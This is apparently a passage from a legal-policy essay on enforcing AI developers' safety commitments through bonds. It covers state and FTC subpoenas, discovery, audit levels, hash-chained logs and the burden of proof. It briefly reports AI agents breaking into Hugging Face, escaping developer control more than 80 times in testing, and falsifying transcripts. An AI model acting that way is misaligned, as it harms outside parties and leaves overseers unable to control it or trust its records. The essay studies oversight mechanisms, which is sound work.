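Two of the agreement's provisions would be worth copying into a bond contract. Under the first, a notice that lacks required information does not count as filed, so OpenAI has a reason to supply everything at the start. A bond contract could similarly bar wide use of a model until the developer had filed a complete set of test results. The second requires OpenAI to give the attorney general the contract that sets out the Safety and Security Committee's approval right, so his office should already have the document that Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose.

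Paragraph 24 sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, where the ordinary rules for gathering evidence would apply. The agreement has no bond, no rule on who bears the burden of proof, no general right to inspect test logs and no fixed sum for a breach. The attorney general's decision not to object depends on the accuracy of what OpenAI told him, and he reserved all his rights. Relying on those terms might help if OpenAI had misled him about the restructuring, but it would be a clumsy response to one skipped test.

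### The first demands after the July incident

The agreement left the attorney general's subpoena powers intact, and within a year he and several other officials were using such powers to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. Officials first worried that evidence might disappear. On 3 August 2026, thirteen days after OpenAI disclosed its role, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts from other states asked the company to preserve eleven categories of material, including internal reviews, complaints about safeguards, and records of how it discovered the intrusion and of earlier intrusions by its models.

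The letter was a request without a court order, but the officials warned that failing to preserve the material could lead to sanctions in later litigation. After receiving the letter, OpenAI could hardly argue that it had not expected a lawsuit.

Alabama, one of the 15 states, went further on 20 August, when its attorney general issued *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007*. It contains 16 requests under the state's deceptive-trade-practices law, with a deadline of 14 September. Many are for existing documents, including everything about OpenAI's discovery of the intrusion. Unlike the METR and Redwood study, the requests have no cut-off dates and extend to OpenAI's own response, so they would cover the early warnings and the decision to let the run continue.

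Other requests required OpenAI to write new answers. It had to describe its safety measures in detail, name everyone involved in the testing and identify every employee who had raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing. The list of employees who had raised concerns would be a good source of witnesses, though those who had complained in confidence might object to being named.

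The instructions would be useful in almost any dispute over a safety commitment. If a document has left OpenAI's possession, the company must describe its contents and give its author, recipients, date and present location. If the document no longer exists, the company must also name the person responsible for destroying it and explain when, how and why. It must report any further loss immediately. Someone at OpenAI would therefore have to state formally what became of the agents' first message board.

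Alabama also demanded technical details that could settle questions of timing. For each electronic file, OpenAI must supply the dates and times it was created and last modified, along with a hash value, a string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. An employee must swear that the search was diligent, that the response is complete to the best of their knowledge and that nobody concealed or altered anything, and must list the people who can testify to this. The sworn statement gives investigators some assurance that the set of files is complete and makes a particular person punishable for lying.

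OpenAI would have had reasonable grounds to ask for narrower requests. One request covered all documents relating to the intrusion or the testing behind it, and the subpoena defines "relating to" as relevant in any way. The volume of the agents' transcripts alone made complete compliance in 25 days unlikely. Neither side appears to have made OpenAI's response public.

### California's subpoena and lawsuit

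The California dispute gives a better idea of what happens when a company resists. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the state opened its investigation in September and sued in mid-November, about seven weeks after serving its subpoena.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Johnson (2026) had asked OpenAI for comment but had received no reply when he reported the suit in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*.

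This is one side's account, and a company may have lawful reasons for a partial answer, such as legal privilege or a dispute over the breadth of the demand. If the account is right, the state had obtained almost no internal records. According to the complaint, OpenAI did admit to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Investigators can tell from that figure how much is missing, but they would need the incident files to judge whether any of those cases involved a broken promise.

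The state could have asked a judge only to enforce the subpoena. Suing gives it the broader tools of civil litigation and lets it seek penalties. The complaint's title page cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws but not SB 53. The unfair-competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total would depend heavily on how the court counted violations. It also allows a plaintiff to rely on breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 could still become relevant. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which would be difficult to prove without internal records.

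No ruling in the case is publicly known as of early December. ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) confirms only the filing and the main allegation.

### Delaware, the FTC and Congress

Delaware's justice department has also served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026), published on 2 November. The department had approved the company's restructuring a year earlier. *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes an older inquiry into different matters, in which 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed the company in June, mainly about advertising, consumer data and the treatment of minors.

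The FTC's investigation extends beyond OpenAI. On 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, its version of a subpoena. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to an agency spokesperson cited in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Individuals at other AI companies received similar demands. These demands for testimony are the latest publicly known step in the investigation.

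The request for marketing materials reflects the limits of the FTC's authority. The agency polices unfair and deceptive practices, so it can most easily act on a broken safety promise that the developer made in public and that could have misled customers. A private commitment to a bondholder might not qualify. The FTC also generally can't impose a civil penalty for a first deceptive practice, although it can order a company to stop and seek penalties if the company disobeys. Its demands for evidence have more force, because it can ask a federal court to enforce them, and a company that defies the court risks punishment for contempt.

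Unusually, the investigation also covers METR, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). Outside evaluators such as METR often hold copies of records that a developer would prefer to keep private. For example, two METR researchers helped write the private report on OpenAI's agents, which quotes passages that OpenAI kept out of the public version. A confidentiality agreement does not normally protect a document from a federal subpoena. If investigators regularly seek evidence from evaluators, they may get a second set of files to compare with the developer's, but developers may respond by showing evaluators less.

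Congress has so far mostly requested information by letter. Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reports that members of a Senate homeland-security subcommittee wrote to Altman for answers. A company can decline to answer a letter with little legal consequence, but a committee can vote to issue a subpoena.

These investigations might uncover proof of a broken commitment without helping a private claimant. Agencies usually keep what they collect confidential unless they bring a case or publish their findings, and they choose which cases to bring. Anyone else who wants the records has to get them another way.

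### What a lawsuit adds

In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four private organisations ask the Superior Court in San Francisco for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They rely on the same unfair-competition law as the state. Unlike the attorney general, however, private plaintiffs must show that they themselves lost money or property, so the groups could lose on that point without seeing any internal logs.

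If a case survives, the plaintiff can use discovery, in which each side must give the other evidence before trial. In California, discovery covers anything relevant to the subject of the case and not privileged. The plaintiff can demand documents and databases, send written questions that the company must answer under oath, and question employees in person. The plaintiff can also name a topic, such as the launch approval for a particular model, and require the company to send the person who knows most about it to testify. Outsiders, such as a cloud provider or an evaluator, can be subpoenaed too.

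A company that withholds records first faces a motion to compel and may have to pay the other side's legal costs. If the court orders it to produce the records and it disobeys, the judge can treat disputed facts as proved, bar a defence or decide the whole case against it. For a developer with a $100 million bond at stake, those sanctions would matter far more than the legal costs.

Legal privilege is probably the most serious limit on what a developer can be forced to hand over. A developer that suspects a breach may ask its lawyers to run the internal investigation and then refuse to disclose their report. This sometimes fails, as it did in 2020, when a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without the prospect of litigation. Privilege also does not cover the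 underlying facts, so an existing test log does not become privileged because someone later sends it to a lawyer.

### Why arbitration is narrower

Developers might well prefer to put bond disputes before an arbitrator because the parties can choose someone who understands model evaluations, and the hearings can be private, which makes it less risky to show sensitive material. But an arbitrator's powers come mainly from the agreement and the procedural rules the parties adopt in it. People who did not sign the agreement usually can't bring a claim under it, so a bond contract has to name the regulator, trustee or group that can act as claimant.

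Arbitrators tend to allow less disclosure between the parties than American courts do. The International Bar Association's rules on evidence, which are common in international cases, require a party to request particular documents or a narrow and specific category of them, and to explain why they are relevant to the case and material to its outcome. A request as broad as Alabama's, for everything related to an incident, would probably fail. An arbitrator can't punish a party for contempt. If a party refuses to hand over documents, the arbitrator usually draws an adverse inference or makes an order on costs, unless someone asks a court to step in.

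Outsiders' records are even harder to obtain. Section 7 of the Federal Arbitration Act, the main US arbitration statute, allows arbitrators to summon "any person" to appear before them as a witness and bring documents. The Second, Third, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits have held that arbitrators cannot use this power to make outsiders hand over documents before the hearing, while the Eighth Circuit has allowed it. In the stricter circuits, arbitrators can sometimes avoid this limit by holding a short hearing just to receive the documents.

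This could easily decide a claim under the example bond. Suppose the developer's own log of the biology test is ambiguous, but an outside laboratory helped run the test and a cloud company recorded the computing the test used. In court, the claimant could subpoena both sets of records well before trial, but in arbitration the claimant might not see either until the hearing had begun, with little time left to examine them or find an expert.

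### What a bond agreement would have to contain

A bond contract can fill most of these gaps, because the developer agrees to the terms before there is a dispute. The example bond would need to include at least the following rights and duties.

**Inspection**

- The adjudicator can appoint an inspector to examine evaluation results, training logs and deployment records for any covered model, including one that the developer uses only internally. The claimant should have to name the model and the test but not prove a breach first.
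- The inspector can run both the tested version and the released version.
- The developer obtains written promises from its outside evaluators and cloud providers to give relevant records directly to the adjudicator. Their consent would avoid most of the difficulty with section 7.

**Retention**

- The developer records each named test when it happens, with the time, the exact model version, the full result and the person who accepted it. It also records when wide use begins, inside and outside the company.
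- It keeps these records, the tested model and the logs of any deletions for five years, or until a pending dispute ends if that is later.
- It reports any loss promptly and gives the details that Alabama demanded about destroyed documents.

**Interviews and sworn statements**

- The adjudicator chooses which employees to question, and they answer under oath. The developer releases former employees from confidentiality duties for this purpose.
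- A named senior officer swears that the developer has searched properly and that its response is complete.

In return, the contract should protect the developer by limiting the number of requests and letting the adjudicator reject those that have little to do with a named test. A claimant with unlimited access could use the bond to learn trade secrets or impose costs on a rival.

None of this will work if refusing is cheaper than complying. Suppose that public evidence gives the claimant a 20 percent chance of winning forfeiture of the $100 million bond, and that the full logs would raise the chance to 60 percent. Handing over the logs would raise the developer's expected loss from $20 million to $60 million, so it would rather pay any penalty below $40 million. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation would barely affect that decision. A charge of $2 million a day, on top of the bond,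 would reach $40 million after 20 days. If the logs would prove the breach outright, withholding them would save the developer an expected $80 million, and the charge would take 40 days to reach that amount.

The contract could instead make persistent refusal a separate ground for losing the entire bond, which is simpler and harder for a developer to avoid by delaying. Both versions carry some legal risk, because California courts can refuse to enforce a contractual charge that was unreasonable when the parties agreed to it. A developer would probably argue that $100 million is out of proportion to a late document. A legislature that required bonds could reduce that risk by writing the consequence of refusal into the statute.

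## How can confidential records be examined and shown to be authentic?

A developer can withhold records without openly defying a demand for them by objecting that they contain trade secrets, dangerous technical detail, users' private conversations or legal advice. Any of these objections may be justified, but the first three are mostly reasons to control who reads the records and how. Normally, only legal privilege justifies keeping them from the adjudicator entirely.

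### Remedies for each objection

American courts deal with trade secrets mainly through protective orders, which limit who may read a document and what they may do with it. Under a strict order, the other side's outside lawyers and approved experts may read the document, but the other side itself may not. The federal court for northern California has a model order for source code, under which the owner shows the code in a secured room on a computer with no network connection. A bond contract could treat training logs the same way.

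*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists further safeguards from other industries, such as temporary accounts that expire automatically and audit trails that record which files a reviewer opened. It also mentions that an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, a risk these measures don't remove. To reduce it, the contract could bar inspectors from working for a rival for a year or two afterwards.

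Dangerous technical detail is often easy to leave out. The questions in a biological-weapons test might help someone make a weapon, but under the example bond the adjudicator rarely needs them. The date, the model version, the number of questions and the score would usually show that the test took place, and the developer could black out the rest.

If the parties disagree about whether a run was valid, somebody has to read the questions. The adjudicator can appoint an expert to do this, publish a ruling with reasons, and put the hazardous passages in a sealed annex that only named people may open. Similarly, in American criminal cases, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 allows a judge to accept a summary, or an admission of the relevant facts, in place of a classified document.

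A claimant who can't see the records can't easily catch an appointed expert's mistakes. It would be fairer to let one expert from each side examine the records too, under the same confidentiality terms. In arbitration, the International Bar Association's rules on evidence also allow an independent expert to read a disputed document and advise on whether the objection to producing it is sound, so the arbitrators don't have to read it themselves.

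Privilege is harder to work around. The company usually starts by producing a privilege log, which lists each document it is withholding, with the date, author, recipients and general subject. A federal judge can often read the disputed documents privately to check whether they are privileged. California's state courts generally can't do this for communications between lawyer and client, as the state's Supreme Court confirmed in *Costco v. Superior Court* (2009). A claimant there has to challenge the privilege using the log and the surrounding facts. The example bond avoids some of this trouble because it requires routine test records, which are hard to present as legal advice.

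### The dispute over ChatGPT logs

The privacy objection has been thoroughly tested in court. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that it had trained its models on Times articles without permission. The case is now one of 16 copyright lawsuits consolidated in federal court in Manhattan, according to National Law Review (2026). The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's output logs, which record its conversations with users, partly to find out how often it reproduced their work.

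The plaintiffs first had to stop OpenAI from deleting the logs. OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days after a user deleted it. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The duty to keep new logs ended in late September under an agreement between the parties, but OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved.

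The parties next disagreed over how many conversations OpenAI should hand over. The news organisations had asked for 120 million, and OpenAI had offered 20 million. OpenAI's sample was drawn at random from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business and education accounts and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Judge Wang rejected that proposal, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported, and on 7 November she ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed.

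OpenAI argued that 99.99 percent of the conversations were irrelevant to the case and that producing them would invade users' privacy. In early December Judge Wang refused to reconsider. She wrote that OpenAI had not shown how users were at risk, because the company would remove identifying details and a protective order would cover the rest, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025).

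Judge Stein affirmed her orders on 5 January 2026, finding that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance (quoted in MLex, *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026). He also accepted that conversations containing none of the plaintiffs' text could be relevant, because they might bear on OpenAI's fair use defence.

On 9 March Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs another 88 million logs, from before it added a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. She also ordered it to produce parts of its president's journal. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that she put off deciding whether to sanction the company.

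These rulings do not mean the conversations were safe to publish. People type names, illnesses and family quarrels into ChatGPT, and software that removes identifying details will miss some of them. The judges relied on both this software and a protective order, which works only because a court can punish the lawyers and experts who break it.

For disputes over safety commitments, the most useful part of the case is that the accused company was not allowed to do the filtering. METR and Redwood had a similar problem at OpenAI, where the company's first selection of transcripts turned out to be unrepresentative. Sample size also matters. If OpenAI was right that 99.99 percent of the 20 million conversations were irrelevant, about 2,000 were relevant, and a sample of 20,000 would have contained about two of them.

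Random sampling can measure how often something happens, but it is a poor way to find one missing item. If the example bond lists 40 tests and the developer skipped one, an inspector who checks ten at random has only a 25 percent chance of picking the skipped test, so the inspector should check all 40. The inspector would seldom need user conversations, because usage counts can prove wide use.

The log dispute was also slow, with nearly eight months passing between the preservation order and Judge Stein's ruling on the sample. A bond contract could save much of that time by specifying the format in which the developer must produce its records.

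### How deep must an inspection go?

Two groups of researchers proposed scales for outside scrutiny in January 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits by how much confidence they justify.

| Level | Typical length and access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to the model, limited documents, some interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and paperwork | Gaps between paperwork and practice; any deliberate concealment |
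| AAL-2 | Months at least; some access to the model's internal workings, samples of test logs, decision records, interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to models, detailed logs, safety-related messages and all relevant staff | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
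| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

AAL-2 is the lowest level that could settle most claims under the example bond. At AAL-1, auditors largely take the developer's word, which is what is in dispute. At AAL-2, they can read test logs and release checklists, re-run a sample of the developer's evaluations, and use statistical signatures to check that the model they examined is the one in use. One example conclusion that Brundage and colleagues give for this level is that auditors had "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment", which is close to what a claimant under the bond would dispute.

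If re-running a test produces a matching score, the reported result is plausible for that model, but the developer could still have run the test for the first time after the complaint. Only dated records can show that the developer ran it before the launch.

AAL-2 auditors also assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. An AAL-2 finding would probably meet a "more likely than not" standard if the claimant alleged that a hurried team forgot a test. If the claimant alleged that staff had forged the log, the adjudicator would need AAL-3, or AAL-2 combined with evidence that the developer doesn't control, such as a cloud company's computing records. Waiting for AAL-3 may not be practical. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

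Brundage and colleagues estimated the cost of AAL-1 at $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 at $1 million or more, and the top two levels at several million dollars a year. They called these loose guesses, and some of them work for organisations that assess AI companies. But even at $3 million, three times the low end of the estimate, AAL-2 would cost 3 percent of a $100 million bond. An inspector examining only one launch could probably do it for less, since the estimates are for company-wide audits.

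Charnock and colleagues proposed a separate scale with confusingly similar names. Their three Access Levels describe what a developer gives outside evaluators who are testing a model for dangerous capabilities:

- **AL1** allows evaluators to query the model and see its outputs, with minimal information about it.
- **AL2** adds limited access to the model's internal workings and substantial information.
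- **AL3** gives full access to those workings, including the ability to retrain the model, and comprehensive information.

Charnock and colleagues believe the levels match three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice, which leaves that word largely undefined. They treat evaluation time separately, and it is often short. For example, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

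None of these levels would settle a claim under the example bond. An evaluator with AL3 access could establish very well what a model can do and still not learn whether the developer tested it before launch. AL2 or AL3 access may include internal evaluation results, which would help, but the adjudicator would also need launch dates, approvals and proof of when each test ran.

Giving auditors deeper access makes leaks more damaging. Brundage and colleagues suggest having auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and using "clean teams" of people who see confidential material but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. A more ambitious method uses secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer where an evaluator can test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. As of January, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had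 tried this only on small systems that were not in commercial use. For the near future, it is more realistic to have auditors examine records in a locked room under a confidentiality agreement.

### The White House timetable for auditors

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are about to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement signed on 29 September 2026. The accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December.

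*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the deadlines the White House published. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

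The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the other deadlines is also awkward, since a company can hire an auditor a month before it has the minimum standards the auditor would check its controls against. A board committee that meets in late January may have very little audit work to read.

Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then audit them, or agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells accredited audits and would gain from stricter rules, but her criticism still holds because an adjudicator would have to ask about each of these points before relying on a favourable report.

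The accord gives an adjudicator no right to see the auditors' findings. The findings go to the company's board committee, and the published commitments do not require the company to give them to a regulator or the public. A court or agency could try to subpoena them. In *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), the Supreme Court refused to protect a financial auditor's working papers from the tax authorities, which suggests that an AI auditor would have trouble claiming special protection. A company might have a stronger basis for withholding the findings if its lawyers commissioned the audit and it claimed privilege.

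A bond contract could avoid that argument by requiring the auditor's terms of engagement to name the adjudicator as a recipient of the full report and working papers. This goes a little further than the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, which would give unredacted reports to boards and executives and, in some cases, regulators.

### How a hash-chained log reveals edits

Even an inspector with full access may be looking at altered records, and the ordinary legal test of authenticity doesn't help much. In US federal courts, a qualified person can certify in writing that an electronic copy is genuine, typically by comparing the files' hash values, or digital fingerprints. A match shows that the copy is identical to the file on the developer's server, but that file could have been changed since launch day.

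A hash-chained log deals with this by calculating each new entry's fingerprint partly from the previous entry's fingerprint. Suppose the developer in the example bond makes three entries. The fingerprints here are invented and have four characters, while SHA-256, a common method, produces fingerprints of 64 characters.

| Entry | Text | What the fingerprint is calculated from | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
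| 1 | 3 March, 09:10: biology test started on version 41 | Entry 1 | 4f2a |
| 2 | 3 March, 17:40: biology test aborted, no valid result | Entry 2 and 4f2a | 91c7 |
| 3 | 5 March, 10:00: version 41 approved for wide use | Entry 3 and 91c7 | d05e |

On 5 March the developer sends the last fingerprint, d05e, to an independent depositary, which records when it arrived. In June a claimant alleges that the developer never completed the test, and an employee decides to alter the log in the developer's favour.

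1. The employee changes entry 2 to "biology test completed, score below threshold".
2. The fingerprint of entry 2 is now different, say 3b88. If the employee leaves the old one in place, anyone who repeats the calculation will see that it no longer fits the text.
3. The employee therefore replaces 91c7 with 3b88. But the third fingerprint depends on the second, so it has to change as well, say to a614, even though nobody touched the text of entry 3.
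4. The log is now consistent with itself, and an inspector who had nothing else would find no fault with it.
5. The adjudicator asks the depositary for the fingerprint from 5 March. It is d05e, the log produces a614, and so somebody has changed the log since that day.

The deposit is essential because anyone who controls the whole log can recalculate the whole chain. If the developer deposits only the last fingerprint, a mismatch shows that something changed but not where. If it deposits all three, the first still matches and the second doesn't, which points to entry 2.

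The depositary never sees the log, so the method protects trade secrets and dangerous detail. But if an entry can only be "pass" or "fail", an outsider could calculate both fingerprints and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to every entry prevents this.

The technique is old and cheap. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, researchers at the telecommunications laboratory Bellcore, described a version of it in 1991, and a company that grew out of their work has published fingerprints in the New York Times classifieds since 1995. A newspaper is a good place to publish them because nobody can recall every copy. Brundage and colleagues list tamper-evident logging across a company's infrastructure only at AAL-4, but a bond requires it only for records of the named tests and launch dates, which should be feasible now.

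Deposits should be frequent because the developer can rewrite anything it has logged since the last one. A daily deposit, plus one immediately before each launch, would leave little time for such changes. The developer should also have to deposit its fingerprints with a single depositary in one numbered series. Otherwise it could keep two versions of the log, deposit fingerprints for both and later produce whichever suited it.

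If the developer deletes its log, the fingerprint d05e still proves that something existed on 5 March, but the text can't be recovered from it. The bond contract could therefore also require the developer to deposit an encrypted copy of each test result, with the adjudicator holding the key. Software companies have long used a similar arrangement, called escrow, to give customers access to source code if the supplier fails. A depositary with full copies would attract thieves, so the contract should exclude the questions and answers from the most dangerous tests or require them to be stored offline.

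A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when somebody made it. If an employee typed "biology test completed" about a test that never ran, the chain would preserve the false entry. It would also preserve false entries by AI agents, such as the transcripts that OpenAI's agents falsified, if the falsification came before the fingerprint. Falsifying records is harder if the testing software writes the entries automatically and includes the raw outputs, because the forger then has to invent thousands of plausible answers instead of one short entry.

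A chain of fingerprints also cannot show that the log is complete. A developer could run the biology test five times on a separate machine and log only the most reassuring run, or put a model into wide internal use without recording the launch. Every fingerprint would still match. An inspector can look for omissions only by comparing the log with records made for other purposes, such as bills for computing time, building access records or the files of an outside laboratory. A day of heavy computing that no logged test or training run explains would not prove a breach, but it would give the inspector a specific day to investigate.

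## Who should carry the burden of proof?

An inspector may find that a log's fingerprints all match but that nobody can explain a day of heavy computing. The adjudicator still has to decide, and a close case may depend on who carries the burden of persuasion. In an ordinary American civil case, the claimant carries it and usually has to produce the initial evidence as well.

Lawyers seldom defend this rule at length. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, finds little content in many of the standard reasons for allocating the burden of production. Economists have justified the rule a little better. Sanchirico (1996), in *The Burden of Proof in Civil Litigation*, explains it as a way to filter out weak cases, since people who will have to prove a claim are less likely to sue on a hunch.

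Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, argue that the rule usually saves money. Their model is about the burden of production, and it assumes that both sides know what the evidence shows. The party with the burden then presents the evidence only if it helps, and the other party presents nothing. If the claimant has the burden, somebody pays to present evidence only when there was a breach. If the developer has it, somebody pays only when there was no breach. The claimant should therefore have the burden if:

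probability of breach × claimant's cost < probability of compliance × developer's cost

People keep most of their legal obligations, so it usually costs less overall to have claimants prove breach than to have defendants prove compliance. In Hay and Spier's illustration, 90 percent of people comply and the claimant's costs are 50 percent higher than the defendant's. The claimant should still have the burden unless the facts already before the court are at least six times as likely after a breach as after compliance.

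### Why a developer might be the exception

The same model explains why courts sometimes put the burden on the defendant. Someone who claims to have repaid a debt has to prove it, because producing a receipt is easy. American taxpayers usually have to prove their case in the Tax Court because they know their own finances, even though the government is demanding the money.

A developer closely resembles the debtor with the receipt. Suppose the developer in the example bond would spend $100,000 to find and present a dated result for the biology test, and the claimant would spend $1 million on an inspection, the low end of the estimate by Brundage and colleagues for an AAL-2 audit. Nobody knows what percentage of disputed launches involve a breach. If it is 10 percent, the expected cost is $100,000 with the burden on the claimant and $90,000 with it on the developer. If it is only 5 percent,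 the figures are $50,000 and $95,000, so the ordinary rule of putting the burden on the claimant is cheaper.

But these figures understate the cost of the ordinary rule, because a claimant against an AI developer usually doesn't know what the files contain. It has to pay for the inspection before it learns whether there was a breach, so its expected cost is $1 million for every dispute it pursues, while the developer's is still $90,000. The gap is wide enough that the claimant's cost would still be higher if some of the inputs were wrong. Compelled disclosure doesn't close the gap, since Hay and Spier count the cost of searching the other side's files, including files that the defendant has truthfully described as useless.

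The developer also chose what to record. If the claimant has the burden, a developer with fewer logs is harder to beat. After the July break-in, for example, a claimant would have had to make up for the alerts that OpenAI's monitoring never produced. With the burden on the developer, keeping good records becomes a way of protecting the bond. (What an adjudicator may infer from a particular gap is a separate matter.)

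There is a serious argument for the ordinary rule, which places the burden on the claimant. Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, treats litigation as a way to influence conduct and finds that, when a dispute is about one party's conduct, placing the burden on the other party gives the strongest incentive to behave well. A bond exists to influence conduct, so this finding would favour the ordinary rule. However, a developer has little to fear from a claimant who must produce a log but can't get access to it. The ordinary rule is therefore hard to defend unless the bond contract gives the claimant real inspection rights.

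### How sure should the adjudicator be?

Deciding who must produce evidence does not determine how strong the evidence must be. One common way to set that standard is to compare the harm from the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability of a breach given all the evidence, C1 the harm from a wrongful forfeiture, and C2 the harm from a missed breach.

- If the adjudicator orders forfeiture, the chance of a mistake is 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C1.
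- If the adjudicator refuses, the chance of a mistake is *p*, so the expected cost is *p* × C2.

Forfeiture has the lower expected loss when *p* × C2 is greater than (1 − *p*) × C1. Rearranging this inequality shows that the decision-maker should find a breach when *p* is greater than C1/(C1 + C2).

Suppose wrongly taking the example bond does $100 million of harm. If missing a breach does equal harm, the threshold is 100/200, or 50 percent, which is the familiar "more likely than not". If missing a breach does $300 million of harm, the threshold falls to 100/400, or 25 percent. An adjudicator who thought a breach 40 percent likely would then order forfeiture, because the expected harm is $60 million from ordering it and $120 million from refusing. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms. Someone else receives the forfeited money, so society's loss from a wrongful forfeiture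 may be well below $100 million, which would lower the threshold further.

Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, shows how to restate such thresholds as a minimum likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence after a breach divided by the chance of seeing it after compliance. If one in ten disputed launches involves a breach, the odds of a breach are 1 to 9 before anyone looks at the evidence. To bring those odds to even, the evidence must be nine times as likely after a breach as after compliance.

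| Cost of a missed breach, compared with a wrongful forfeiture | Find a breach above | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| One third as much | 75 percent | 27 |
| The same | 50 percent | 9 |
| Three times as much | 25 percent | 3 |

The top row is close to the "clear and convincing" standard, which federal judges in a survey Kaplow cites put at almost exactly 75 percent on average. A bond contract that adopted this standard would treat a wrongful forfeiture as three times as bad as a missed breach, which is an odd choice for a promise to test for biological weapons.

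A 25 percent threshold would also do far more than move the burden of persuasion. If the standard is "more likely than not", moving that burden changes the result only when the evidence is exactly balanced. With a 25 percent threshold, the developer forfeits unless the adjudicator is at least 75 percent sure that it complied.

### Why Kaplow objects to counting errors

The error-cost rule takes the cases that reach the adjudicator as given. Kaplow objects that the threshold also affects how people behave beforehand, and so which cases arise. He imagines a town where the police ticket parked cars at random and a court upholds half the tickets by flipping a coin. Since paying the meter doesn't change a driver's chance of being fined, nobody pays. The court therefore never punishes an innocent driver, even though the system does nothing to deter violations.

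The same thing can happen with a bond. Suppose that skipping the biology test would let a developer launch two weeks sooner and earn an extra $10 million, and that claimants notice 30 percent of skipped tests.

- At a 50 percent threshold, claimants have enough evidence to win 30 percent of those disputes. The developer's expected loss is 0.3 × 0.3 × $100 million, or $9 million, so skipping the test pays.
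- At a 25 percent threshold, they win half. The expected loss is $15 million, and the developer runs the test.

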